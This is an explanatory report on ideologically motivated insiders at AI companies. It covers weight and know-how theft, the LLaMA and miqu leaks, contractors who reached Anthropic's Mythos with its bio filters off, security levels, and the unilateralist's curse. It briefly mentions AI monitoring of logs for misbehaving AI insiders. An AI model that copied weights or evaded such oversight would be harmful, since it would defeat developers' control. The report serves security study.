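# Ideologically motivated insiders at AI companies: open-source idealists, safety activists and nationalists

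## Insiders, their motives and what an AI company has to lose

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems or secrets. At a company that develops advanced AI, insiders include researchers, engineers, contractors who label training data, partners who run the computers and outside users approved for special access. Some insiders abuse their access for money or revenge, while ideologically motivated insiders break access rules mainly to serve a belief, cause or allegiance.

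Five convictions matter most as motives for insiders at AI companies: that models should be open to everyone, that the company is reckless, that an AI system is conscious, that nobody should have a monopoly on such a powerful technology, and that another country deserves their loyalty. People can hold any of these for a whole career without breaking a rule, and some companies publish models for anyone to download. A conviction becomes a security problem when it leads someone to misuse their access.

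*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank IAPS, divides the harm a rogue insider could do into sabotage of the company's own AI research, direct misuse of a model (for a large cyberattack, say) and copying a model out of the company. According to the guide, companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any release, sometimes in variants without the usual safety filters. An employee may therefore have access to a stronger and less guarded model than any customer has.

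### Weights and know-how

Training a large language model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model produces useful output. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a stolen copy is much cheaper because the thief doesn't need training data, research staff or a training run. The thief does need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

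RAND expected the weights of leading models to take up terabytes and to keep growing. Their size makes unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice or prevent.

Once a copy of a model is out, the developer cannot recall it. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse or log any request, ban a user, repair a flaw or switch the model off. It can do none of these things to a copy on someone else's machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), on which over 30 countries and international bodies advised, explains the problem for open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for download. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. Users can also remove the safeguards by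 further training, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. All of this also applies to a stolen model, and the thief lacks the reputation, legal exposure and customers that give a legitimate developer reasons to be careful.

How much one theft would matter is debatable, because the public may soon have similar models anyway. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. That lead is still much of what a leading company sells. It also gives the developer time to learn what a model can do and build protections, which a theft would cut short.

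The company's other great asset is its algorithmic insights, the know-how for building and training models, which is held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company with a year's lead in methods gets about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much out of the same hardware.

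Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but the people who work with insights have to know them, so insights can leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a screen that a visitor happens to see, often without ill intent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated human intelligence operations and weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states. But an insight is of little use without the engineers, data and computers to apply it, so stolen insights would mainly help another developer, or a state that has one. Almost anyone who can rent enough hardware could use stolen weights.

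### Five acts that are easy to confuse

Press coverage and company statements can run together several kinds of conduct that differ in law and in consequence:

- Lawful disclosure means reporting a concern through channels that law or company policy protects. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, staff of the company, which makes the Claude models, can report breaches of the policy anonymously or by name, and the company undertakes to protect them from retaliation.
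- Public resignation means leaving and saying why, without taking or revealing anything confidential.
- A leak is the unauthorised release of confidential material to the public, the press or another outside party.
- Theft for a recipient means taking material to hand to one chosen party, such as a rival company or a foreign government, usually in secret.
- Sabotage is deliberate damage to a model, system or project by someone with access to it.

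Disclosure and resignation don't violate access rules, even when they embarrass the employer. Disclosure is harder to distinguish from a leak, because giving a document to a regulator can be legally protected while giving the same document to a reporter can breach a contract. A public leak differs from theft for a chosen recipient in who gains. The leak gives everyone the same material, while the theft gives the recipient an advantage that lasts only as long as others don't have it.

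Each belief makes some of these acts more likely and others less likely. Someone who thinks models should be open has little reason to sabotage one or to pass it quietly to a single buyer. A public leak of the weights fits that belief, and it has to succeed only once.

Unlike an open-source idealist, an insider who thinks the company is reckless has a reason not to release the weights, since doing so would put what they see as a dangerous model beyond anyone's control. Disclosure, resignation and leaking embarrassing documents fit this belief much better. In an extreme case, someone convinced that a project must not be finished might conceivably sabotage it, though this may also wreck safety work they care about.

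An insider who believes that an AI is conscious would most naturally appeal on its behalf, inside the company or in public, perhaps with leaked conversations as evidence. If they feared that the company would delete the system, they might try to copy it or obstruct the deletion. An insider who opposes monopoly wants someone else to have the technology too, so they would tend to steal it for a rival or leak it publicly, which is a blunter way to do the same. An insider loyal to another country would also tend to steal the technology, but with a strong interest in secrecy, because a spy who stays in post can keep passing on secrets. In a serious conflict between states, sabotage also becomes more plausible.

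These are tendencies that follow from each belief's goals. They can't be used to predict what a particular believer will do, and most believers will probably do none of the five.

### Why people betray secrets, and how anyone knows

The standard counterintelligence scheme sorts spies' motives into money, ideology, coercion and ego, often shortened to MICE. Money covers greed and debt, coercion includes blackmail and threats to relatives, and ego includes vanity, resentment and the wish to feel important. The insiders in this report fall under ideology.

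MICE is useful, but its categories are cleaner than real cases, because most offenders have several motives at once. An engineer might believe models should be free, have just missed a promotion and accept a payment from the people who receive the files. Money, ideology and ego all describe this engineer correctly, and choosing one is partly a matter of taste. Offenders also mostly explain themselves after being caught, when a defendant has every reason to disguise greed as principle and a prosecutor may have reasons to do the opposite. MICE is therefore better for describing past cases than for identifying the next offender.

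Delaney and colleagues apply a different framework to AI companies: means, motive and opportunity. Means are what a model would let an insider do beyond what public models already allow. Opportunity depends on how many people have access at each tier and who keeps the logs. For motive, they suggest reporting on security vetting, records of security violations and statistics on how the company manages insider risk. Most of this information concerns procedures and conduct, which a company can document without determining what anyone believes.

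### The record of weight theft

As of December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft. RAND stated in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. Both statements can be true because RAND was referring to Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose weights leaked after the developers had shared them with outsiders.

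Several incidents in 2026 are relevant, but none is a confirmed theft of weights. In April an outside tip alerted Anthropic to misuse by a few contractors at data-labelling firms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took weights. The contractors were clearly insiders, but their misuse of the model fits none of the five acts above.

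In September, IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reported that US agencies had accused six companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. Extraction usually means training a new model on an existing one's answers, which requires neither a copy of the weights nor an insider's help. In October, financially motivated criminals from outside the company broke into Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, and a cloud provider it used. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that what they reached included billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". The last category is vague, but the list doesn't mention weights.

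The case nearest to an insider theft is also from October, when the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer is charged with using or endeavouring to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). While the investigation was still running, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). If the allegation is true, the target was conversations among executives, where insights are shared.

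The lack of confirmed thefts of model weights is less reassuring than it sounds. Copying leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice a theft, and one that does has commercial reasons not to say much. Outsiders can conclude little more than that theft of weights has not been both common and conspicuous.

### Security levels and company promises

RAND's 2024 study grades a company's defences by the strongest attacker they could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers working opportunistically with modest means, and level 3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the leading state cyber services, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable of those services. Level 3 fits an employee who acts alone, but one working for a foreign intelligence service has that service's money, tools and patience,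 and is better thought of as part of a level 4 or level 5 attack. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for insights. Its first two levels are ordinary security practices. Level 3 adds formal data classification and an insider-threat programme, and they consider it within reach of leading companies today. Levels 4 and 5 would change daily life at a research company by requiring isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

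Company commitments are mostly vaguer than either scale. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks are organised mainly around what a model can do, such as helping to make biological weapons, and cover insiders under security measures. Some developers have committed to protecting model weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. OpenAI's framework, which Delaney and colleagues quote, calls for safeguards "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to guard against insider threats.

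Anthropic has been the most explicit about which insiders its protections don't cover. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, set out a security standard called ASL-3 for models that could help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk, defined in a footnote as risk from insiders with no persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who had persistent access to those systems or could request temporary access, and insiders compromised by a state.

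The labels are slightly misleading, because an insider with access to the weights counted as sophisticated and one without it as basic, whatever their skill. The standard therefore did not cover the employees best placed to leak a model out of conviction. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, that a jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This is reasonable for a thief with one customer, but it works less well for an open-access idealist, who would want to give the model to as many people as possible. One such employee with access could do so.

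Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer defines the two kinds of insider risk. Anthropic now says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it is unclear whether these now cover the risk from employees with access to weights. When AI could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for, among other things, concerning behaviour by human or AI insiders. It also recommends that the whole industry be able to show, by then, that even insiders with the highest access could not do much more to cause a catastrophe, and it extends the necessary controls to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

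*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda that draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The agenda includes personnel vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, but this is not among its ten most important priorities, most of which concern technology, government strategy or information sharing.

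## Leaks in the name of open access: Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's miqu

RAND counted two leaks of model weights, those of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's miqu. They are the best-known cases that resemble an open-source idealist releasing a model, but outsiders know much less about the leakers' motives than that description implies.

### LLaMA, February to July 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presents the launch as a public release in the spirit of open science, but outsiders had to apply for access. Meta considered applications case by case from academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Successful applicants got a link to download the model files. OpenAI,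 by contrast, let the public use its newest models only through a website or a programming interface, so its customers had no copy to pass on.

About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum. A torrent spreads a file among the people who download it, so there is no central server to shut down. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, the user posted it on Thursday 2 March, in a thread where people tested chatbots for role-play. Other accounts give 3 March. Someone then asked Meta, on the project's GitHub page, to add the torrent link to save bandwidth. The request included Meta's application form, which the magazine took as a dig at the application process.

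The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer who had the official version, compared the two and told The Verge that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, did much to spread the LLaMA models. He later published the full text of an interview with The Verge under the username shawwn. He had started downloading the torrent but didn't want to wait more than 16 hours for it to finish. He found the private link that Meta had sent to the original recipient among the partly downloaded files, and it still worked. Presser announced the link on Twitter, and Meta shut it off within about two hours. He then spent ninety minutes putting a copy on a storage service that didn't charge for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people used the copy. All four models came to about 235 gigabytes,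 which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Meta never denied the leak but refused to discuss its source. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* carries the company's full statement, in which a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy. Meta also sent takedown requests to hosting sites. One, a copyright notice dated 20 March (Meta, 2023), targeted Presser's GitHub repository, which held a download script. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, including the original and its copies, but such notices could not remove the torrent.

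By that time people were running LLaMA on hardware they owned. The programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which was first described as "hacked in an evening", as Willison recalls. It relied on quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. On 11 March Willison (2023) reported running the smallest LLaMA on a laptop, where it occupied only 4 gigabytes. A week later the model-hosting company Replicate called the amount that people had already built "ridiculous" in *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023).

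Others trained the models further. Stanford researchers made Alpaca, a version that followed instructions, and the research group LMSYS made Vicuna. Starting from existing weights takes far less computing than training from scratch. *Open-source Language Models* (Huang, 2023) lists 8 processors for Vicuna's training and 384 of the same type for BLOOM, a large open model that a volunteer project had trained from scratch.

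Many people had legitimate copies of LLaMA, so some of its best-known uses, good and bad, might have happened without llamanon's leak. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta.

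Still, people in the industry thought the leak mattered. An internal document by a Google researcher, which an anonymous person leaked on a public chat server, argued that open-source AI would outcompete both Google and OpenAI. The passage quoted by Search Engine Journal dates the change to the LLaMA leak, when the open-source community got its first really capable model. SemiAnalysis' *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, which first published the document, cautioned that it was one employee's opinion and that SemiAnalysis disagreed with it.

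Meta continued to release model weights after the leak. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, how the company had vetted LLaMA's recipients and whether it had considered letting them use the model without giving them its files. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat beyond reaffirming the company's commitment to open science. On 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for most commercial uses. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission and barred everyone from using the model to improve a competing one (Fortune, 2023).

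### miqu, January 2024

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The same day, an anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it. The model did surprisingly well on tests and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, so people began to guess at its origin. According to VentureBeat, some suspected Mistral of leaking it deliberately, since the company was known for releasing models without fanfare.

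A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model, which he described as old, quantised and watermarked. He said Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had lawfully published six months before the leak, to get a few selected customers started quickly, and had distributed it "quite openly".

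Mistral seemed relaxed about the leak. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mensch did not ask for the files to be taken down, and instead joked on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". The leaked model was old, so Mistral lost little, and Mensch used the same statement to advertise better models to come.

### Who the leakers were, and how a developer can tell

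Neither leaker has been publicly identified, and neither is known to have worked for the developer. For miqu, the evidence is Mensch's statement, which attributes the leak to an employee of a customer he did not name. Mensch was in a position to know, but a chief executive also has reasons to blame a leak on someone outside the company.

The evidence about who leaked LLaMA is indirect. Presser doubted that a Meta employee was responsible, because the link in the torrent was the kind Meta sent to approved applicants. He inferred this from the files, without knowledge of Meta's records, and someone else might have obtained an applicant's link. Even so, an approved outside user is the most likely source.

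Outsiders with approved access count as insiders in this report, so both leaks were insider leaks, or more precisely failures of trusted outside access. Neither company could supervise these people as it would its own staff. The Decoder cites numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta granted access without asking much. The comments are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a process meant to reach researchers all over the world.

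Both cases involved ways of tracing a copy. Presser expected Meta to compare the link in the torrent with its list of links, which would have led to one approved applicant. Analytics India Magazine describes an identifier that Meta had built in to catch leakers, which may be the same link. Meta never announced a result.

A watermark is harder to lose by accident or remove on purpose because it is in the model itself. The developer can alter some weights too slightly to affect the output noticeably, or train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If the developer gives each recipient a different mark and keeps a list, it can trace a public copy to whoever received it. Mensch didn't explain what kind of watermark miqu carried, or whether Mistral used it to find the customer.

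Tracing has limits as a defence against idealists. Quantisation or further training may damage the mark, and a mark that survives may identify only a company with hundreds of employees. Tracing also works only after the copy surfaces, when a public leak is already irreversible. The prospect of being caught may deter a customer's employee who is merely enthusiastic, but it will have less effect on someone prepared to lose a job for the cause.

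### What anyone knows about motive

The only detailed first-hand account is by Presser, who was not the leaker. He had no authorised access to LLaMA, so he wasn't an insider. His account is useful as evidence of what someone who willingly spread the weights was thinking.

Presser described both a principle and more personal motives. In the description of the shawwn repository, he called "power to the people" an overused trope but thought it important that individual hackers could experiment with the tools that professional researchers have. He was also impatient with the slow torrent and curious to try the largest model. When Meta cut off the link, he found the idea of getting round this "too enticing" to resist, and the thousands of downloads that followed were "very gratifying". In the MICE scheme this would be ideology with a good deal of ego, though the proportions can't be determined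 from the interview.

Presser also offered two excuses that have little to do with ideology. He said the torrent already existed, so determined people could get the model whatever he did. He also said Meta would hurt its reputation if it pursued people for using something it advertised as open. The original leaker could not use the first excuse, since the leak itself made the model available, but the second might have appealed to llamanon as well.

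Any ideological motive for llamanon or the miqu leaker is only an inference. The bandwidth joke suggests contempt for the application process, but llamanon may not have made it. The choice of forum suggests that somebody wanted a better chatbot for role-play. Mensch was describing another person's state of mind when he used the word "over-enthusiastic", which could fit a believer in open models, a fan of Mistral or an employee showing off.

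The choice of targets doesn't settle the leakers' motives either. The leaks hit Meta and Mistral, two of the companies friendliest to openness, though OpenAI and Google would have been more natural targets if hostility to closed AI had been the main cause. The simplest explanation is that Meta and Mistral had handed out model files and OpenAI and Google hadn't, so the leaks are better evidence of opportunity than of belief.

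### The case for free information

The beliefs that people attribute to the leakers go back to the programmers who gathered around MIT's computers from the late 1950s, whose ethic the journalist Steven Levy described in *Hackers* (1984). These programmers held that access to computers should be unlimited, that all information should be free, and that people should distrust authority and promote decentralisation. Their argument was mainly practical. They reasoned that nobody can repair or improve a system they aren't allowed to look inside, and that copying a program takes nothing from the person who already has it.

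Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, turned this into a duty to act. The *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (2008) addresses insiders, namely the students, librarians and scientists whose institutions pay for access to academic journals. Swartz argued that they had no right to keep this privilege to themselves, and urged them to share passwords, copy journals and post them on file-sharing networks. Swartz called sharing a "moral imperative" and considered the private capture of public culture the real theft. US prosecutors charged Swartz in 2011 over bulk downloads of articles from JSTOR, a digital library. Swartz died in 2013, before the case came to trial.

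Most arguments for open weights are milder in tone. In the Llama 2 announcement, Zuckerberg argued that open source lets many more developers build with a technology. Others add that wide testing finds flaws a single company would miss, and that openness keeps a few companies from dominating, a concern with its own literature. In their U.S. Senate (2023) letter criticising Meta, Blumenthal and Hawley accepted much of this, including the points about safeguards and corporate domination.

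These are all reasons for a developer to publish its own model. A leaker received the model on conditions, so to justify the leak they must also show either that the conditions weren't binding or that something important enough outweighed them.

Swartz argued that journal articles should be free because taxpayers had funded much of the research, the authors had mostly given it away for nothing, and people in poorer countries could not afford to read it. Parts of this argument apply to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text by people who were never asked for permission. Presser could have made this point from experience, since he had compiled Books3, a collection of books used to train LLaMA. But Meta also paid for the computers and the research, which is a larger contribution than a journal publisher makes to a paper. And successful applicants for LLaMA already had the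 access they wanted, and had accepted terms to get it.

Swartz appealed to the tradition of civil disobedience, whose best-known practitioners broke the law openly and accepted the penalty, partly to show that they were sincere. An anonymous post on 4chan gives no such evidence of sincerity. Secrecy doesn't prove a bad motive, since a leaker may only want to avoid the penalties, but it means the public can't ask the leaker why they did it.

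The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, added a rule to Levy's list about using public data and protecting private data. The rule was written to protect people's privacy, not trade secrets, but it shows that even many people who liked the slogan "all information should be free" found it too broad.

Together, the texts make a strong case for publishing but a much weaker one for breaking a confidence. A breach is easiest to justify when the public has already paid for the material, its release can't hurt anybody and there is no lawful way to release it. Model weights usually fail at least one of these conditions.

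### Replies from trust, safety and property

Stella Biderman, who directed the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, objected to the LLaMA leak, telling The Verge that if people don't respect good-faith attempts to share technology, developers will find it harder to release anything. The objection is serious in principle, but later events gave it little support, since Meta released Llama 2 far more widely and Mistral reacted mildly to its own leak. Those companies had commercial reasons to be open, however, and a developer with fewer such reasons might have reacted as Biderman feared.

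A leak is also a poor way of sharing, because it favours the least scrupulous users. *Runaway LLaMA*, which otherwise supports openness, argues that bad actors will use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers respect the rules, as the Stanford team did. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but accessible to any malicious person who looked for it.

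The direct safety argument is that people could misuse a released model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote at the time that each wide release was a gamble because models had broadly unknown capabilities. The senators listed fraud, malware and harassment among the likely abuses. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute ten days after the launch, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan countered that slightly weaker models had been public for years and that very little of the predicted wave of malicious use had been documented.

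For LLaMA, Kapoor and Narayanan had the stronger argument at that moment, though ten days is too soon to judge, and the result can't be applied to stronger models. Presser seemed to agree. Asked whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, he answered "No, but we're not there yet", and he expected that AI might become dangerous within the following ten years. By his reasoning, leaking is acceptable only for now, and each person who holds a copy has to decide alone when it no longer is.

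The argument that the weights were Meta's property is less clear than Meta's notice made it look. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, because they are produced by a training process rather than written by a person. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* relays a Business Insider report that Meta had used copyright to protect Llama while arguing against applying copyright law to others in the same way. But a weak copyright claim would not excuse the leaker, because a licence is an agreement, and a recipient who breaks it has broken a promise regardless of who owns the weights.

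### Mythos and access without the files

In April 2026, a few people in a private group on Discord, a chat service, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model the day it was announced. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 companies because the model was good at finding security flaws. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed where to find the model, using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. This may be the contractor misuse described in the previous section.

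Little has come out about what the group wanted. According to the report, its members had been using Mythos continuously, but not for cyberattacks. The report mentions no ideological cause, and their conduct doesn't look much like a campaign for open access, since they kept the model to a small circle. Curiosity or the pleasure of having something exclusive would explain it at least as well, though they might have shared more if they could have.

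They probably couldn't, because nothing in the reporting suggests they ever had the weights. This makes the headline's word "leaked" misleading. Anthropic could cut off the group's access to the model, while Meta could only try to get copies of LLaMA taken down.

A company that lets others use a model without giving them its files still has to trust the people who have access. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across the 40 companies could probably use Mythos, and said that unauthorised access "was bound to happen".

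### What lawful open weights do to the motive

In March 2023, people had few lawful ways to get a capable language model for their own computers. Huang found that open-source work depended heavily on a few rich companies, especially Meta. That has changed. In November 2026, Willison was using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba on a laptop to interpret the weights of other models. Open-weight models are now so close behind closed ones that a leak saves the public months of waiting, whereas it once gave them something they couldn't lawfully get.

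This should weaken the motive for people like Presser, who mostly wanted to try things out. It also lets believers in openness act on their views lawfully by working for a company that publishes its weights. Someone who still takes a job at a closed laboratory has presumably accepted some secrecy, though people do change their minds after they join.

Good models that are free to download can also encourage leaks. They make a closed model look like an exception that needs a justification, and an insider may feel that leaking it only brings forward a release that will happen anyway. Tools for shrinking and running a leaked model are also much better than they were in 2023.

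On balance, the supply of lawful models probably makes this kind of leak less tempting for most people, but two leaks by unidentified people are far too few to test the idea. This supply offers the least protection where a leak would be worst. An open-access idealist has no lawful substitute yet for a model like Mythos, which its developer holds back because of what it can do.

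## Acting alone for safety: the GPT-2 copy of 2019 and the unilateralist's curse

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a computer science student in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was keeping from the public. He planned to publish his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) had introduced the model in February, but the company released only a much smaller version because it feared malicious uses.

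Leahy had never worked for OpenAI and took nothing from it, so he was not an insider. But he faced a similar choice to an insider with a copy of the weights: he could put the model online by himself, and nobody could have undone the release.

According to Leahy's technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the project took about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google supplied the expensive part, the computing power, free through a programme for researchers. In a separate essay of some 11,000 words, Leahy explained why he wanted to publish, arguing among other things that the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He also asked readers to change his mind if they could.

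A week later he decided against publishing. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the LessWrong forum that shares its title with Leahy's second essay and quotes it at length, describes how he changed his mind. He first talked for an hour with three OpenAI employees, who were friendly and told him about dangers he hadn't considered, but he still wasn't convinced. Talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, changed his mind. Leahy reasoned that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, even those that turn out to be wrong. He thought publishing would undermine that habit. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

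Less was at stake than Leahy had thought. In *Addendum*, which he posted the same day, he admitted that he had "acted rashly" and tested his copy badly. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 109 against 8.6 for OpenAI's model (lower is better). He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had already released, though he thought others might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one. A commenter on LessWrong suspected that Leahy had taken the most flattering way out of an embarrassment. The post's author replied that an hour of attention from OpenAI hadn't swayed Leahy, which counts against vanity as the main motive. Leahy agreed that the gesture was symbolic. His decision is therefore weak evidence of what someone would do with a really dangerous model.

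Leahy's decision to withhold his copy of GPT-2 also didn't keep a copy off the internet. Later that year a team at Brown University published a replica that scored about as well as OpenAI's model on most datasets. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) put the computing cost at about $50,000 and noted that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had built the replica. The team argued that withholding such a model achieved little, and that people needed large models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November. Leahy had not turned against openness. By 2021, when The Jim Rutt Show interviewed him about the open model GPT-J in *Currents 038* (2021), he was a leading member of EleutherAI, the group that had released it.

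### How one misjudgement decides for everyone

At least two parties could have released a full-size copy of GPT-2. One held back, but the other released its copy, so the model became public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by the Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), named this problem. When many people can each take an action alone, and each acts on their own view of the common good, the action will be taken more often than it should be, because the person who most overestimates its value tends to decide for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

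Nobody in this argument is selfish, or even biased on average. Their only fault is ordinary error. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who kept quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction until war broke out, then told colleagues for fear of a German bomb and so set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. (Theodore Hall, the subject of a later section, made a very different decision alone on the same project.)

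The model is short. Let the action have a true value m, positive if it does more good than harm. Each of N people sees m plus an independent error, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each acts if their estimate is above zero. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, one person refrains with probability Φ(−m/s), and the chance that at least one person acts is

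P = 1 − Φ(−m/s)^N

Suppose m = −1 and s = 1, so the action is harmful and a typical error is as large as the harm. One person refrains with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and acts by mistake 16% of the time. All twenty members of a group refrain with probability 0.84^20, about 3%, so there is a 97% chance that someone acts.

To bring the group's risk back to 16%, each person must act only if their estimate exceeds a higher threshold, t. For twenty people, t satisfies Φ(t + 1)^20 = 0.84. Each person must therefore refrain 99.1% of the time, so t + 1 is about 2.4 and t is about 1.4.

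| People able to act | Chance that someone acts if each demands an estimate above 0 | Estimate each must demand to bring the risk back to 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.4 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.9 |

In practice nobody knows m, so nobody can set the bar this exactly. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best bar for someone who knows only that such actions are good about as often as they are bad, and that their values vary as much as the errors do. That bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

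A higher bar rarely prevents a good action when many people are prepared to act. If the action were good, with m = +1, and twenty people each required an estimate of at least 1.4 before acting, the chance that at least one would act is still over 99.9%. If nineteen of them would never act whatever they believed, the chance falls to about a third. The effect of a higher bar therefore depends on how many people would act on their own judgement, which may be far fewer than the number with access.

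### Leaking evidence, publishing weights and sabotage

Suppose twenty employees of an AI company have seen the same worrying test results. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, the "optimist" is the employee who expects the most good from breaking the rules, usually the one most pessimistic about the company. This employee might leak the evidence, publish the weights or sabotage the next training run. The curse is stronger for some of these actions than for others, partly because some mistakes are easier to undo.

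Publishing the weights is the least reversible, since the copies stay in circulation even if later evidence shows that the leaker was wrong.

Leaking evidence falls in the middle. The documents stay public and an innocent colleague's reputation may not fully recover, but the company can respond and outside experts can correct a false impression. A leak that includes technical secrets is much closer to publishing weights.

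Sabotage of a training run is the most reversible if the company notices, since it can repair the damage and repeat the training by spending more money and time. If nobody notices, it may be among the least reversible. A damaged model could go into use, and researchers could mistake the damage for a flaw in their training method and draw false lessons about safety.

Reversibility can't settle the ethics alone, because by that measure sabotage would often be the best option. It also matters whether anyone else can check the insider's judgement. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to find such problems. A regulator or a careful journalist can similarly check evidence from an employee, so a false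 alarm may go no further. If an insider publishes weights or commits sabotage in secret, no one else has a later chance to reject the decision.

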